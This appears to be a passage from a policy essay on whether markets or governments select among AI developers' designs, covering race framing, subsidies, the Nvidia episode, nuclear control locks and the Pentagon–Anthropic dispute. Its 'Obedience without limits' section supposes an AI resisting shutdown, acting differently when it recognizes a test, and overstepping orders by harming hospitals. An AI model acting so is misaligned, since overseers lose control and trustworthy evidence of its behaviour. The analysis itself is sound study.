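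The same prospectus gives some support to the other side. According to Nolan's account of the risk factors, Anthropic told investors about its dispute with the Pentagon and about possible nationalization. It expects some of the damage from the dispute to come through customers, who might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Such losses would look commercial in a company's accounts even though a government had caused them, so comparing state revenue with other revenue will understate the state's power over the company.

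### Race framing as a political tool

If markets do most of the selecting, the frequent talk about China among politicians and executives needs another explanation. Two law articles argue that race framing is largely a way to defeat regulation. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an essay on the website Lawfare, argue against the idea of a race itself. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that abandoning safety rules would bring security, and asks whether that belief is correct.

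Much of Arbel and Tokson's evidence comes from Washington. In one of his first acts in office, President Trump rescinded President Biden's order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies. Six months later the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race", which promised to cut red tape. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said, in announcing a hearing, that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations." That month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but Congress did not enact it. The head of a technology trade group defended the moratorium as important in the race against China, a lobbyist complained that a state-by-state system would slow the country down, and advertisements for the moratorium warned against letting China get the upper hand.

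Abiri also cites what the companies told the government. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting comments for its plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and argued that state rules could weaken American competitiveness and national security. Google described a global competition in AI and asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri also found that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Nobody was proposing to regulate frontier language models then, so at least one large company was using the Chinese threat against whatever rule it faced.

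This shows that people who would gain from lighter rules use race framing, but it doesn't show that they disbelieve it. Abiri writes that national security concerns are central to the framing, along with commercial interests. Amodei used a version of it while asking for more regulation, arguing that not building AI at all could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Within days, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, used the same framing against Amodei's proposal. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that he asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

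Some of Arbel and Tokson's own evidence is hard to explain as lobbying. They quote Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, who ordered the military to build AI into a variety of its systems and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." This sounds like a buyer stating a preference about designs, since an official who wanted only to reduce companies' paperwork would have no need to say it.

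### Why the race may have no winner

Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor fails because AI development has no finish line. The United States could win the race to the Moon by landing there, but a country that builds the best AI system of 2026 still has to compete in 2027. They argue that a lasting victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission, and that politicians who talk about winning should say whether they mean that.

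They also argue that knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked and was where to put their effort, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Abiri cites measurements showing that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

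Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips have lasted for decades, because both technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They also concede that an AI able to improve itself might compound its advantage, but they doubt it would, since returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the bottlenecks. If they are right, rivals who reached the same stage a little later would catch up.

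If Arbel and Tokson are right, the leaks that make a national lead temporary also make a company's lead temporary. They describe laboratories that change places on the leaderboards every month and customers who switch between models based on cost and convenience. Under those conditions, a company that gets ahead still can't relax. Automated research might not give any leading company a lasting advantage, but going without it might still ruin one. Their case against the national race is therefore also largely a case that commercial competition leaves companies little slack.

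### What the two governments are doing

Arbel and Tokson argue that Washington is giving up ordinary regulation to pursue a victory it hasn't defined. They accept that an American lead is worth having, and think the sensible way to keep it is through chips, data centers and electricity. They say less about Beijing's intentions, and describe Chinese laboratories mostly as quick imitators that have had to use computing power sparingly. Like Rendall and colleagues, Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race could start one. Their reason is that each government's investments look aggressive to the other.

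Abiri thinks both governments are sacrificing regulation, in comparable but not identical ways. He admits the evidence on China is more circumstantial, since outsiders must infer its motives from speeches and successive drafts of rules. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In July 2023 China issued rules for generative AI that dropped the draft's blanket licensing system and its unrealistic standard of truth and accuracy. The final rules kept algorithm filings, security assessments and strict control of content.

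Abiri writes that Chinese leaders treat AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival and pare back any restraint that might slow it. The two requirements deleted from the 2023 rules are weak evidence for this, since most of the others survived. In April 2025 Xi also told the Politburo to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges." The retained rules protect the party's control of information, so they don't prove that Beijing puts safety first, but a government that cared only about speed would have dropped more of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that Americans largely made up the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence fits the 2023 rules at least as well as Abiri's does.

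### How a false story can still select

The belief that the United States is in an AI race with China can change which American developers grow, even if it is wrong about China. If a law required every developer to test a new model for six weeks before releasing it, careful developers would lose nothing, because careless ones would have to wait too. If legislators repealed that law, or never passed it, because they thought it would help China win, a developer that still tested for six weeks would reach its customers six weeks after a rival that didn't test.

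Price's formula can show the effect. Take four companies of equal size that depend entirely on private money. Two of them keep testing (z = 1) and grow by a factor of 1.2, and two stop (z = 0) and grow by 1.3. The covariance is −0.025 and average fitness is 1.25, so

Δz̄ = −0.025 / 1.25 = −0.02

The careful companies' share of the industry falls from 50 to 48 percent in one period. The government treats all four companies alike, so the state's covariance is zero and, under the formula, the whole loss comes from the market.

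A repeal that covers every developer doesn't favor any of them, so it seems right to classify it as commercial selection with a constraint lifted. The government still bears much of the responsibility, because its decision is the reason caution puts a company at a disadvantage. It therefore makes sense to study customers when predicting which developers will grow, but to study legislators when trying to change the outcome.

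If legislators restored the testing law while the rivalry with China continued, it would be possible to tell market selection from state selection. The market would stop selecting against testing, because no company could gain by skipping it. A government that was selecting for speed would keep rewarding faster developers, perhaps with contracts, or would neglect to enforce the law. It would be just as informative if relations between the two countries improved but the law was not restored. If careful developers still lost business, that would point to selection by customers. The kind of buyer they lost would also be evidence. Private customers abroad have little reason to please American officials, so losses there point to the market, while losses concentrated among federal agencies and their contractors point to the state.

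It is unclear how much selection has worked this way so far. The order that Trump rescinded imposed reporting requirements, which probably slowed no one much, and the moratorium failed. The larger effect may come from rules that were never written, which is hard to measure.

Abiri's argument also makes the effect look smaller. He thinks well-designed rules cost companies little and can even speed up innovation. If so, careless developers gain little when the rules disappear. But much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and Amodei's description of six weeks as very substantial suggests that some kinds of caution are a significant burden in AI, even if filling in reports is not.

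Arbel and Tokson leave open whether the race puts real pressure on laboratories or gives them a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Easing the race would make laboratories more careful if the pressure is real, but otherwise they would find another excuse. Arbel and Tokson expect that without a policy based on racing, companies would still compete as normal but would take more time over testing, if only to avoid liability. Their prediction is plausible where courts can impose heavy costs, but they offer no example of an AI company behaving that way.

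### What follows for bounded aims

If the commercial view is right, AI companies' freedom to build systems with bounded aims depends on how intensely they compete with each other. Better relations between the United States and China would not restore that freedom, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing for the same customers, and each would still expect to lose some by selling a less capable model.

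A thaw between states could help indirectly, because it would take away one of the best arguments against regulation. Legislators would then still have to impose a limit on every developer. The companies could also try to agree on a limit among themselves, which is easier when there are few of them. Mowshowitz notes in his commentary on Amodei's second essay that OpenAI wants to pace development too. But a release date is far easier to check than a limit on how a rival trains its models, so an agreement about timing would be easier to keep than one about design.

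Markets may also leave more room than wars for less capable systems. Arbel and Tokson observe that customers don't all choose the smartest system, since they also care about cost, speed, style and reliability. A bank that wants a model to check documents may have no use for one that can run a research program. A bounded design could survive on such customers, even if it were less capable overall, if it were cheaper or more reliable at the work they needed. This would be harder if automated research made unbounded models better and cheaper at everything, including checking documents.

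## The view that state backing shelters developers and rewards control

A bounded AI system could do worse than its rivals at every task and still survive if a government kept funding its developer. Governments have kept shipyards and weapons makers open long after private customers would have let them close. Much of the economics of state support is therefore about how it weakens selection. Governments under intense rivalry also cared a great deal about controlling their nuclear weapons, sometimes enough to accept weapons that were less ready for use. This suggests that state backing may leave more room for bounded AI systems than a contest between states would seem to allow.

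### Firms that expect a rescue

János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, noticed in the 1970s that state-owned firms in socialist Hungary gave little attention to costs. A firm that lost money could expect a subsidy, a tax exemption, or a loan it wouldn't be forced to repay. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, meaning the expectation that a government will cover a favored firm's losses. He and Ágnes Matits later studied the accounts of Hungarian firms and found that taxes and subsidies removed most of the difference in profit between successful and failing firms.

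Even before any rescue takes place, managers who expect one have less reason to cut costs, and they spend more time trying to win over the officials who might help them. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, compare the promise to let a failing firm fail to other commitment problems, in which someone would gain by making a promise now but will have good reason to break it later.

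Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 why the promise is hard to keep. Suppose a government spends 100 to start a project that turns out to be bad. The project will return 120 if the government spends another 100, and nothing otherwise. No government would knowingly pay 200 for 120. But once it has spent the first 100, it can either pay another 100 and get 120 or get nothing, so it pays. Firms can foresee this, so they propose bad projects as readily as good ones. Dewatripont and Maskin thought that many small lenders would refuse more credibly than one large one, since none of them could easily afford the second payment.

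American capitalism has produced soft budget constraints too. In 1971 Lockheed, a large weapons maker, was close to bankruptcy after losses on an airliner and a military transport plane. Congress guaranteed $250 million of its bank loans, in a bill that passed the Senate by one vote. Lockheed repaid the banks, so the guarantee cost the government nothing directly, but it gave other weapons makers a reason to expect similar treatment. If competition improves firms mostly by frightening them, as Backus's study of concrete plants suggests, a rescue can remove much of that benefit even when it costs the government nothing.

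### Paying for costs

Nobody knows in advance what a new kind of bomber will cost, so few companies want to develop one at a fixed price. The US Defense Department often agrees instead to reimburse a company's allowable costs and add a fee. Federal law caps a fixed fee at 15 percent of the estimated cost for research and development and at 10 percent for most other work. If the estimate is $1 billion and the fee is $100 million, a company that spends $1.2 billion is reimbursed in full and still earns $100 million. Spending less would have saved the government money but earned the company nothing more on that contract. It could also hurt the company later, because officials often use past costs to negotiate the next price.

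This system favors companies already in it because they have the security clearances, the factories, and the accounting systems that government auditors require. The political scientist James Kurth described a "follow-on imperative" in the early 1970s, after noticing that when a major aerospace production line neared the end of its work, the government usually found it a new contract. By the Defense Department's count in 2022, the number of large aerospace and defense contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s, but this happened mostly through mergers, so much of the work stayed with incumbents.

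AI developers have had less of this protection. They mostly sell the government access to models they have already built for private customers, and American procurement rules favor fixed prices for commercial products. Even an established contractor can lose a lot of money under a fixed price. Boeing lost more than $7 billion this way on a tanker aircraft for the Air Force. An AI developer would be protected if a government paid it to build a special military model and agreed to cover whatever it cost.

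Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a way to judge which industries deserve state support. They multiply three quantities: how important an asset is, how much of its benefit or risk falls outside the firms or military units that handle it, and how far those outside effects help one nation relative to its rivals. A low value for any of them makes the overall score low. High barriers to entry, as in aircraft engines, can raise the second quantity because private firms then invest less than the nation needs.

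Frontier AI has high barriers too, so the few firms that might have slack because competition is weak are also plausible candidates for state support. But American investors have put enormous sums into frontier AI, which makes it hard to argue that the market invests too little. Ding and Dafoe also criticize how governments choose strategic technologies. They found consistent missteps in how the United States identified them during its rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and 1990s.

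### Chinese subsidies and productivity

The effects of support depend partly on how a government divides it among firms. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) describes two capable firms that, without intervention, will often choose different industries to avoid competing with each other. A subsidy open to both can bring them into the same industry, where they can escape competition only by innovating. A tax holiday for just one of them doesn't change which industries they choose, which is an argument against backing national champions.

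They tested this on China's medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, using about 1.07 million yearly observations of domestic firms with at most a minority state stake. For each firm, they measured how widely the government spread subsidies among the other firms in its industry. They added up the squares of those firms' subsidy shares, as antitrust agencies do with market shares, and subtracted the total from one. The measure is zero if a single firm gets everything and approaches one if many firms get small shares. Leaving out the firm's own subsidy reduced the risk of mistaking officials' tendency to favor strong firms for an effect of the policy.

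Productivity was 3.9 percentage points higher when subsidies were fully dispersed among firms than when a single firm received them all. The difference was about 10 points for tax holidays and 8 for cheap loans. These estimates compare the same firms over time, but officials may still have spread support most widely in industries that were already improving. In the baseline results for subsidies, the evidence was weaker for the paper's other main idea, that support works better in industries that are already competitive. The estimate was 0.002, with a standard error of 0.003.

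The benefit would also be smaller in an industry with few firms. If a government supported three AI developers equally, each developer's two competitors would split the remaining money evenly, and the measure would reach only 0.5. Taken literally, the estimate for subsidies would then imply a gain of just under two percentage points.

In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) found that less productive Chinese companies tended to receive more subsidies, and that they fell further behind afterwards. Since 2007, companies on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose and briefly describe each direct subsidy they receive. The total rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. Branstetter, Li and Ren sorted these subsidies by purpose and compared them with estimates of each company's productivity. Even subsidies for research or better equipment were not associated with faster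 productivity growth, although employment did rise with subsidies.

*Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a brief from the Stanford research center SCCEI, also reports that a company's size was the best predictor of its subsidies. The rise in employment later reversed, possibly because companies had manipulated their numbers to qualify.

Aghion and colleagues found that firms were about 1 percent more productive when they received a subsidy, while Branstetter and colleagues found a negative relationship between subsidies and productivity. The difference may come from the samples. Branstetter and colleagues studied companies listed on the stock exchanges, which are larger, and state-owned companies received 70 percent of the subsidies in that group in 2015. Aghion and colleagues left out firms with majority state ownership. Branstetter and colleagues also call their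 analysis largely descriptive, and direct subsidies are only one of many ways Chinese governments help companies.

Subsidies can also produce inventions without making a company stronger. Howell (2017), in *Picking 'winners' in China*, matched subsidized firms with similar unsubsidized ones and found that subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced firms' economic performance there. Firms may also exaggerate their research to qualify for support. Branstetter and colleagues describe research by Chen and others on a Chinese tax cut for firms whose research spending passed a threshold, which found that a substantial share of the reported research spending was other expenses relabeled as research. A government that paid AI developers for having safe designs would face the same problem, since a developer could relabel its existing work more easily than it could change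 its training methods.

### Nvidia in November 2026

The American government intervened at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use to train their models. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence operation had targeted him, which Beijing denies. The chair of the board then told investors that the directors did not intend to bring him back. Six days later, they unanimously reinstated him (Basu, 2026, *Nvidia's one-man board*).

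In its announcement, NVIDIA wrote that the board had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was confident, based on that input, that Huang posed no security risk. The company did not name the officials or disclose what they told the board, according to *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (The New Indian Express, 2026). President Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them" (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that Huang's allies had argued to Trump that Huang was too big to fail.

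Basu calls the episode a de facto bailout of the AI industry. In *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, Osmonbekov (2026) groups it with the administration's interventions at Intel and U.S. Steel and cites an expert who calls the pattern "chaotic state capitalism."

Trump supplied an assurance about national security, which only a government could give. This was not strictly a soft budget constraint, because Nvidia was very profitable and received no money. Its shares rose by about 30 percent that day. Some of the rise may reflect a new belief that Washington will protect the company, but investors also wanted Huang back, and we can't tell from the share price how much each contributed. The board changed its mind under pressure from the president, and the market was pushing it the same way.

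The case also fits poorly with the idea that governments shelter companies to beat a rival, because protecting a national champion conflicted with guarding against China. Basu reports that Trump dismissed warnings from his own intelligence agencies, and that the officials and Republicans most worried about China saw the scandal as a threat to American technology. Trump said the fall in Nvidia's stock was probably a factor but that the long term mattered more. He also had a personal interest. According to Gioino, his Nvidia shares were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, although the White House says outside advisers manage them.

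Nvidia sells chips to many kinds of developers, so supporting it does little to favor one design over another. Open models may be an exception. Curi and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President Vance valued Huang as a champion of open models, which they preferred to the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. If that preference affected their decision, the government was protecting Nvidia partly because the company supports open models.

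### Cautious and reckless firms under shelter

Price's formula can show how shelter weakens selection. Take two developers of equal size, one with a bounded design (z = 1) and one without (z = 0). Suppose customers prefer the unbounded one, so the bounded developer shrinks to 0.8 times its size while the other grows to 1.2 times. The covariance is −0.1 and average fitness is 1.0, so the bounded developer's share of the industry falls from 50 to 40 percent. Now suppose the government makes up any decline, so that neither developer can shrink. The bounded one stays the same size while the other still grows to 1.2 times, which gives a covariance of −0.05 and an average fitness of 1.1. The bounded developer's share then falls to about 45.5 percent, a loss of about 4.5 percentage points instead of 10.

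This calculation is the same if the weaker developer is careless. If customers and insurers had turned away from a developer whose agents kept damaging their systems, the same guarantee would have kept it in business. A company that expects the government to cover the cost of an accident also has less reason to prevent one. Since Chinese subsidies went mainly to large companies, a small laboratory with a careful design probably couldn't count on support, while a large, reckless one might.

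### Always and never

The kind of design a government shelters depends on what it wants from AI. Armed forces need weapons that always go off when a legitimate commander orders it and never otherwise. Most ways of preventing unauthorized use also make authorized use less certain, a problem that the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma of nuclear weapons in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

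Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon has one lock, which fails to open for the right code one time in 100 and opens for an intruder one time in 1,000. Adding a second, independent lock reduces the intruder's chance to one in a million. But both locks must open after a genuine order, so the chance that the weapon stays locked when it is needed rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. An officer who expects to need the weapon may well consider that risk too high.

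American politicians faced a version of this choice in 1960, when members of a congressional committee visited NATO bases in Europe. They saw allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with a lone American sentry as the main obstacle to an unauthorized takeoff. Engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory developed permissive action links, switches that keep a weapon from detonating until somebody enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

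Many officers resisted the links because a switch adds a part that can break, and an enemy attack could kill the people who hold the codes. The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's long-range bombers and missiles, resisted for years. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that it had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros, which the Air Force disputes. The US Navy kept the links off its submarine missiles because a submerged submarine may be unable to receive a code, and instead required several officers to act together. In Britain, the government's chief scientific adviser recommended similar locks in 1966, and the Royal Navy objected to any suggestion that its officers might disobey.

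Kennedy's order is good evidence that rivalry doesn't always prevent control. He gave it during one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, even though the locks could only make the weapons less ready. The locks also let the United States keep its bombs on allied aircraft without fully trusting every ally. But they were inexpensive and left the bombs just as powerful. A limit that made an AI system much less capable would be harder to defend.

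The dispute also shows that people within a government want different things from what it buys. Political leaders worried most about unauthorized use, while commanders worried most about failure in a war. AI systems are likely to divide them similarly. A model that refuses orders breaks the "always" requirement, and a model that takes steps nobody ordered breaks the "never" requirement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage restrictions concerned the "always" requirement, because officials did not want a supplier to decide which lawful orders its model would carry out.

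Ruling parties have another reason to value control, because the people who command a country's weapons can use them against its leaders. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge found that regimes that fear a coup often promote officers for loyalty, limit their training and keep decisions at the top, even though this makes their armies fight worse. Such leaders might also prefer a less capable AI system that is easier to control. China's rules on generative AI fit that pattern, since they kept strict control of content while dropping other requirements.

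### Obedience without limits

None of this makes a controllable system bounded. A permissive action link determines when a bomb can explode, but it doesn't reduce the size of the explosion. Similarly, an AI agent could meet both requirements, waiting for an order and stopping whenever its commander told it to, and still be a maximizer that pursued its task as far as possible in between. If a general ordered it to disable an enemy's power grid, it might take hospitals offline as well, because neither the order nor its design ruled that out.

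Governments that want control might still favor some limits on AI systems. A system that pursues a goal without limit has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can achieve nothing afterwards, and a government that understood this would see a threat to its authority. Military rules already contain limits of scope and time. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required them to complete their attacks within a time and area that matched their commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask their operator for further instructions. Safety researchers want similar limits, although the directive's apply to a single attack and not to the aims of a general-purpose model.

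A government would also find it much harder to check that an AI model will obey than that a bomb's coded switch will work. Engineers can test the switch many times and inspect its parts. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a long record of obedience is weaker evidence that it will keep obeying. Officials who wanted a dependable system might therefore prefer limits that don't rely on the model's cooperation, such as a separate program that blocks certain actions. Scientist AI's guardrail is such a limit, but a government that controlled it could choose the threshold.

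### Seconds to decide

Defending a ship against missiles can require an instant response, which Danzig reported rules out human control. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 meters a second, slightly below the speed of sound, may appear on a ship's radar only about 25 kilometers away. The crew then has less than a minute and a half to respond, or less than half a minute if the missile is three times as fast. American warships therefore carry the Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without further approval once the crew sets it to automatic. Nuclear commanders faced the same problem, and in the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorized some of them in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to consult him.

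Delegation on these terms can still be narrow. The Phalanx protects one ship at short range, and its crew can turn it off. But speed makes it hard to meet the "never" requirement even in narrow systems. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which also rely heavily on automation, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. If both sides in a war kept automating more decisions, machines' authority could extend from a single ship to a whole campaign.

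In Talmadge's account of the Iran–Iraq War, Saddam Hussein responded to this kind of pressure. In the first years of the war he kept tight control of Iraq's army, and his officers often had to wait for permission from Baghdad. After several defeats, including the loss of the Faw peninsula in 1986, he allowed parts of the army better training and gave their commanders more freedom. These units retook Faw in 1988. Saddam had accepted a weaker army while he feared a coup most, and he loosened his control when he began to fear losing the war. A government that prefers obedient, narrowly limited AI in peacetime could also change its mind if it began to fear losing a war.

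## How much pressure the US government has put on developers

The Pentagon wants AI models that will carry out any lawful order, and in early 2026 it tried to make Anthropic supply one. When the company refused, the government told federal agencies and military contractors to stop dealing with it. The US government has not publicly treated any other American AI developer so harshly. Anthropic published its revenue several months later, so readers can compare what the government threatened to take away with what private customers were paying.

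### A contract with two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, that the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, she writes, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, won awards with the same maximum value that summer.

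The terms were already fairly loose. Pentagon staff could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor stop it from breaking these two prohibitions.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, defended the one on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough, and the one on surveillance by arguing that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

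On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," but said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He gave the company three days to agree and threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he might use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

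Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses.

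Federal agencies complied quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that same day, and State Department staff received an internal message with instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission acted the following week. None of these agencies had its own dispute with the company. Private customers rarely leave a supplier all at once, but a government can coordinate many buyers, which is part of why its preferences put strong pressure on developers.

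But negotiations continued in private. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

In 2010 Congress defined a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth used the 2010 law and another from 2018 against Anthropic, which had to challenge them in different courts.

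Lin heard the case about the older law. On March 26 she blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under that law while the case proceeded. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government would probably appeal.

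Anthropic did worse in the case about the 2018 law, where the federal appeals court in Washington declined on April 8 to suspend that designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3, and Anthropic filed a second challenge (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

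On September 25 the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority found that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

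On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending in early December.

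The two rulings imply that the government was selecting against different traits. If Katsas is right, the Pentagon objected to the usage restrictions themselves, and any developer that kept similar ones could expect similar trouble. Lin thought the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public. On her account, a developer that wanted the same restrictions might have kept them by negotiating privately. The restrictions had been in place for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk. This fits Lin's account better, although the Pentagon may have cared less about them before it planned to use AI so widely.

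Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company," and Hegseth accused it of arrogance and of trying to seize a veto over military operations, but neither mentioned China or any other rival country in his announcement. The dispute is therefore good evidence that the US government will try to punish a developer, but much weaker evidence that rivalry between states makes it do so. Rivalry may still have contributed, since a government that felt no military threat would have less reason to care about Anthropic's terms.

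Katsas's worry about overly constrained models could also apply to models designed with bounded aims. Anthropic's restrictions were contract terms, so they could not make Claude shut down, but a model designed to stop at a limit on time or effect could stop in the middle of an operation. A court that accepted the Pentagon's reasoning about Claude would probably accept it more easily for such a model.

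### The losses Anthropic claimed

In the Washington case, Anthropic submitted evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions of dollars, possibly billions, according to Clearinghouse. In California it estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." That would be a serious loss for a company whose annualized revenue in February was about $14 billion, according to Particle News.

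There is less evidence about the deals Anthropic actually lost. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency, so the damage had already spread beyond the military. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and some investors had similar concerns. Trade associations whose members sell to the government told Lin's court that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships.

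Lin called the company's forecast "unrebutted," meaning the government offered no evidence against it. That is a low standard for a forecast by a company trying to show the court how badly it would suffer. The forecast also assumed that the court would let all the measures take effect. Defense News reported a stronger claim in September, that the designation had already cost Anthropic billions of dollars in lost business.

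### What customers and investors did

Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by early June, when it announced that it had filed a confidential draft prospectus. That was more than three times the February figure. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Anthropic later reported $17.0 billion, more than twelve times its revenue in the same quarter of 2025. By then, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year.

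Investors were not deterred either. They paid $94 billion in the November offering, and about $92 billion of that went to the company itself before fees, based on share counts in Anthropic (2026). That $92 billion was about 460 times the most the company could have earned from the Pentagon agreement over two years.

Anthropic had a weak third quarter by its own standards, with revenue growing by only 45 percent in three months. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to competition, because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He wasn't trying to measure the effect of the Pentagon dispute, which may also have contributed to the slowdown. But the shift he describes happened quickly and followed the quality of the models, as the commercial view would predict.

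### The state's share in numbers

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. At the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion, Anthropic was earning $67.2 billion a year, so the agreement would have supplied about 0.15 percent of its revenue. Suppose that g, the weight of the state in a company's growth, equals the state's share of revenue, and round it up to 0.002. For the state's pull to equal the market's, its covariance must be larger than the market's by a factor of

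(1 − g) / g = 0.998 / 0.002 = 499

In the earlier example of four invented companies, customers' preferences made one pair grow by a factor of 1.3 and the other by 1.2, a difference of 0.1. To cancel this at g = 0.002, the government would need to create a difference of about 50. It could do so by buying nothing from the pair it disliked and fifty times as much as before from the other. If it merely banned one pair and bought as much as before from the other, the difference would be 1. Under these assumptions, a ban outweighs customers' preferences only when g is above about 9 percent.

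The agreement's share of Anthropic's revenue depends on when it is measured. Anthropic signed the agreement in the third quarter of 2025. Its own figures imply that it took in less than $1.42 billion that quarter, or under $5.7 billion a year, so the agreement could have supplied nearly 2 percent of its revenue at the time. The table also includes the losses Anthropic claimed. The company gave only ranges, so the table's figures of $0.5 billion for the Pentagon-related losses and $3 billion for the total are assumptions.

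| Money at stake | Annualized revenue | g | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, $0.1 billion a year | $67.2 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 0.0015 | 671 |
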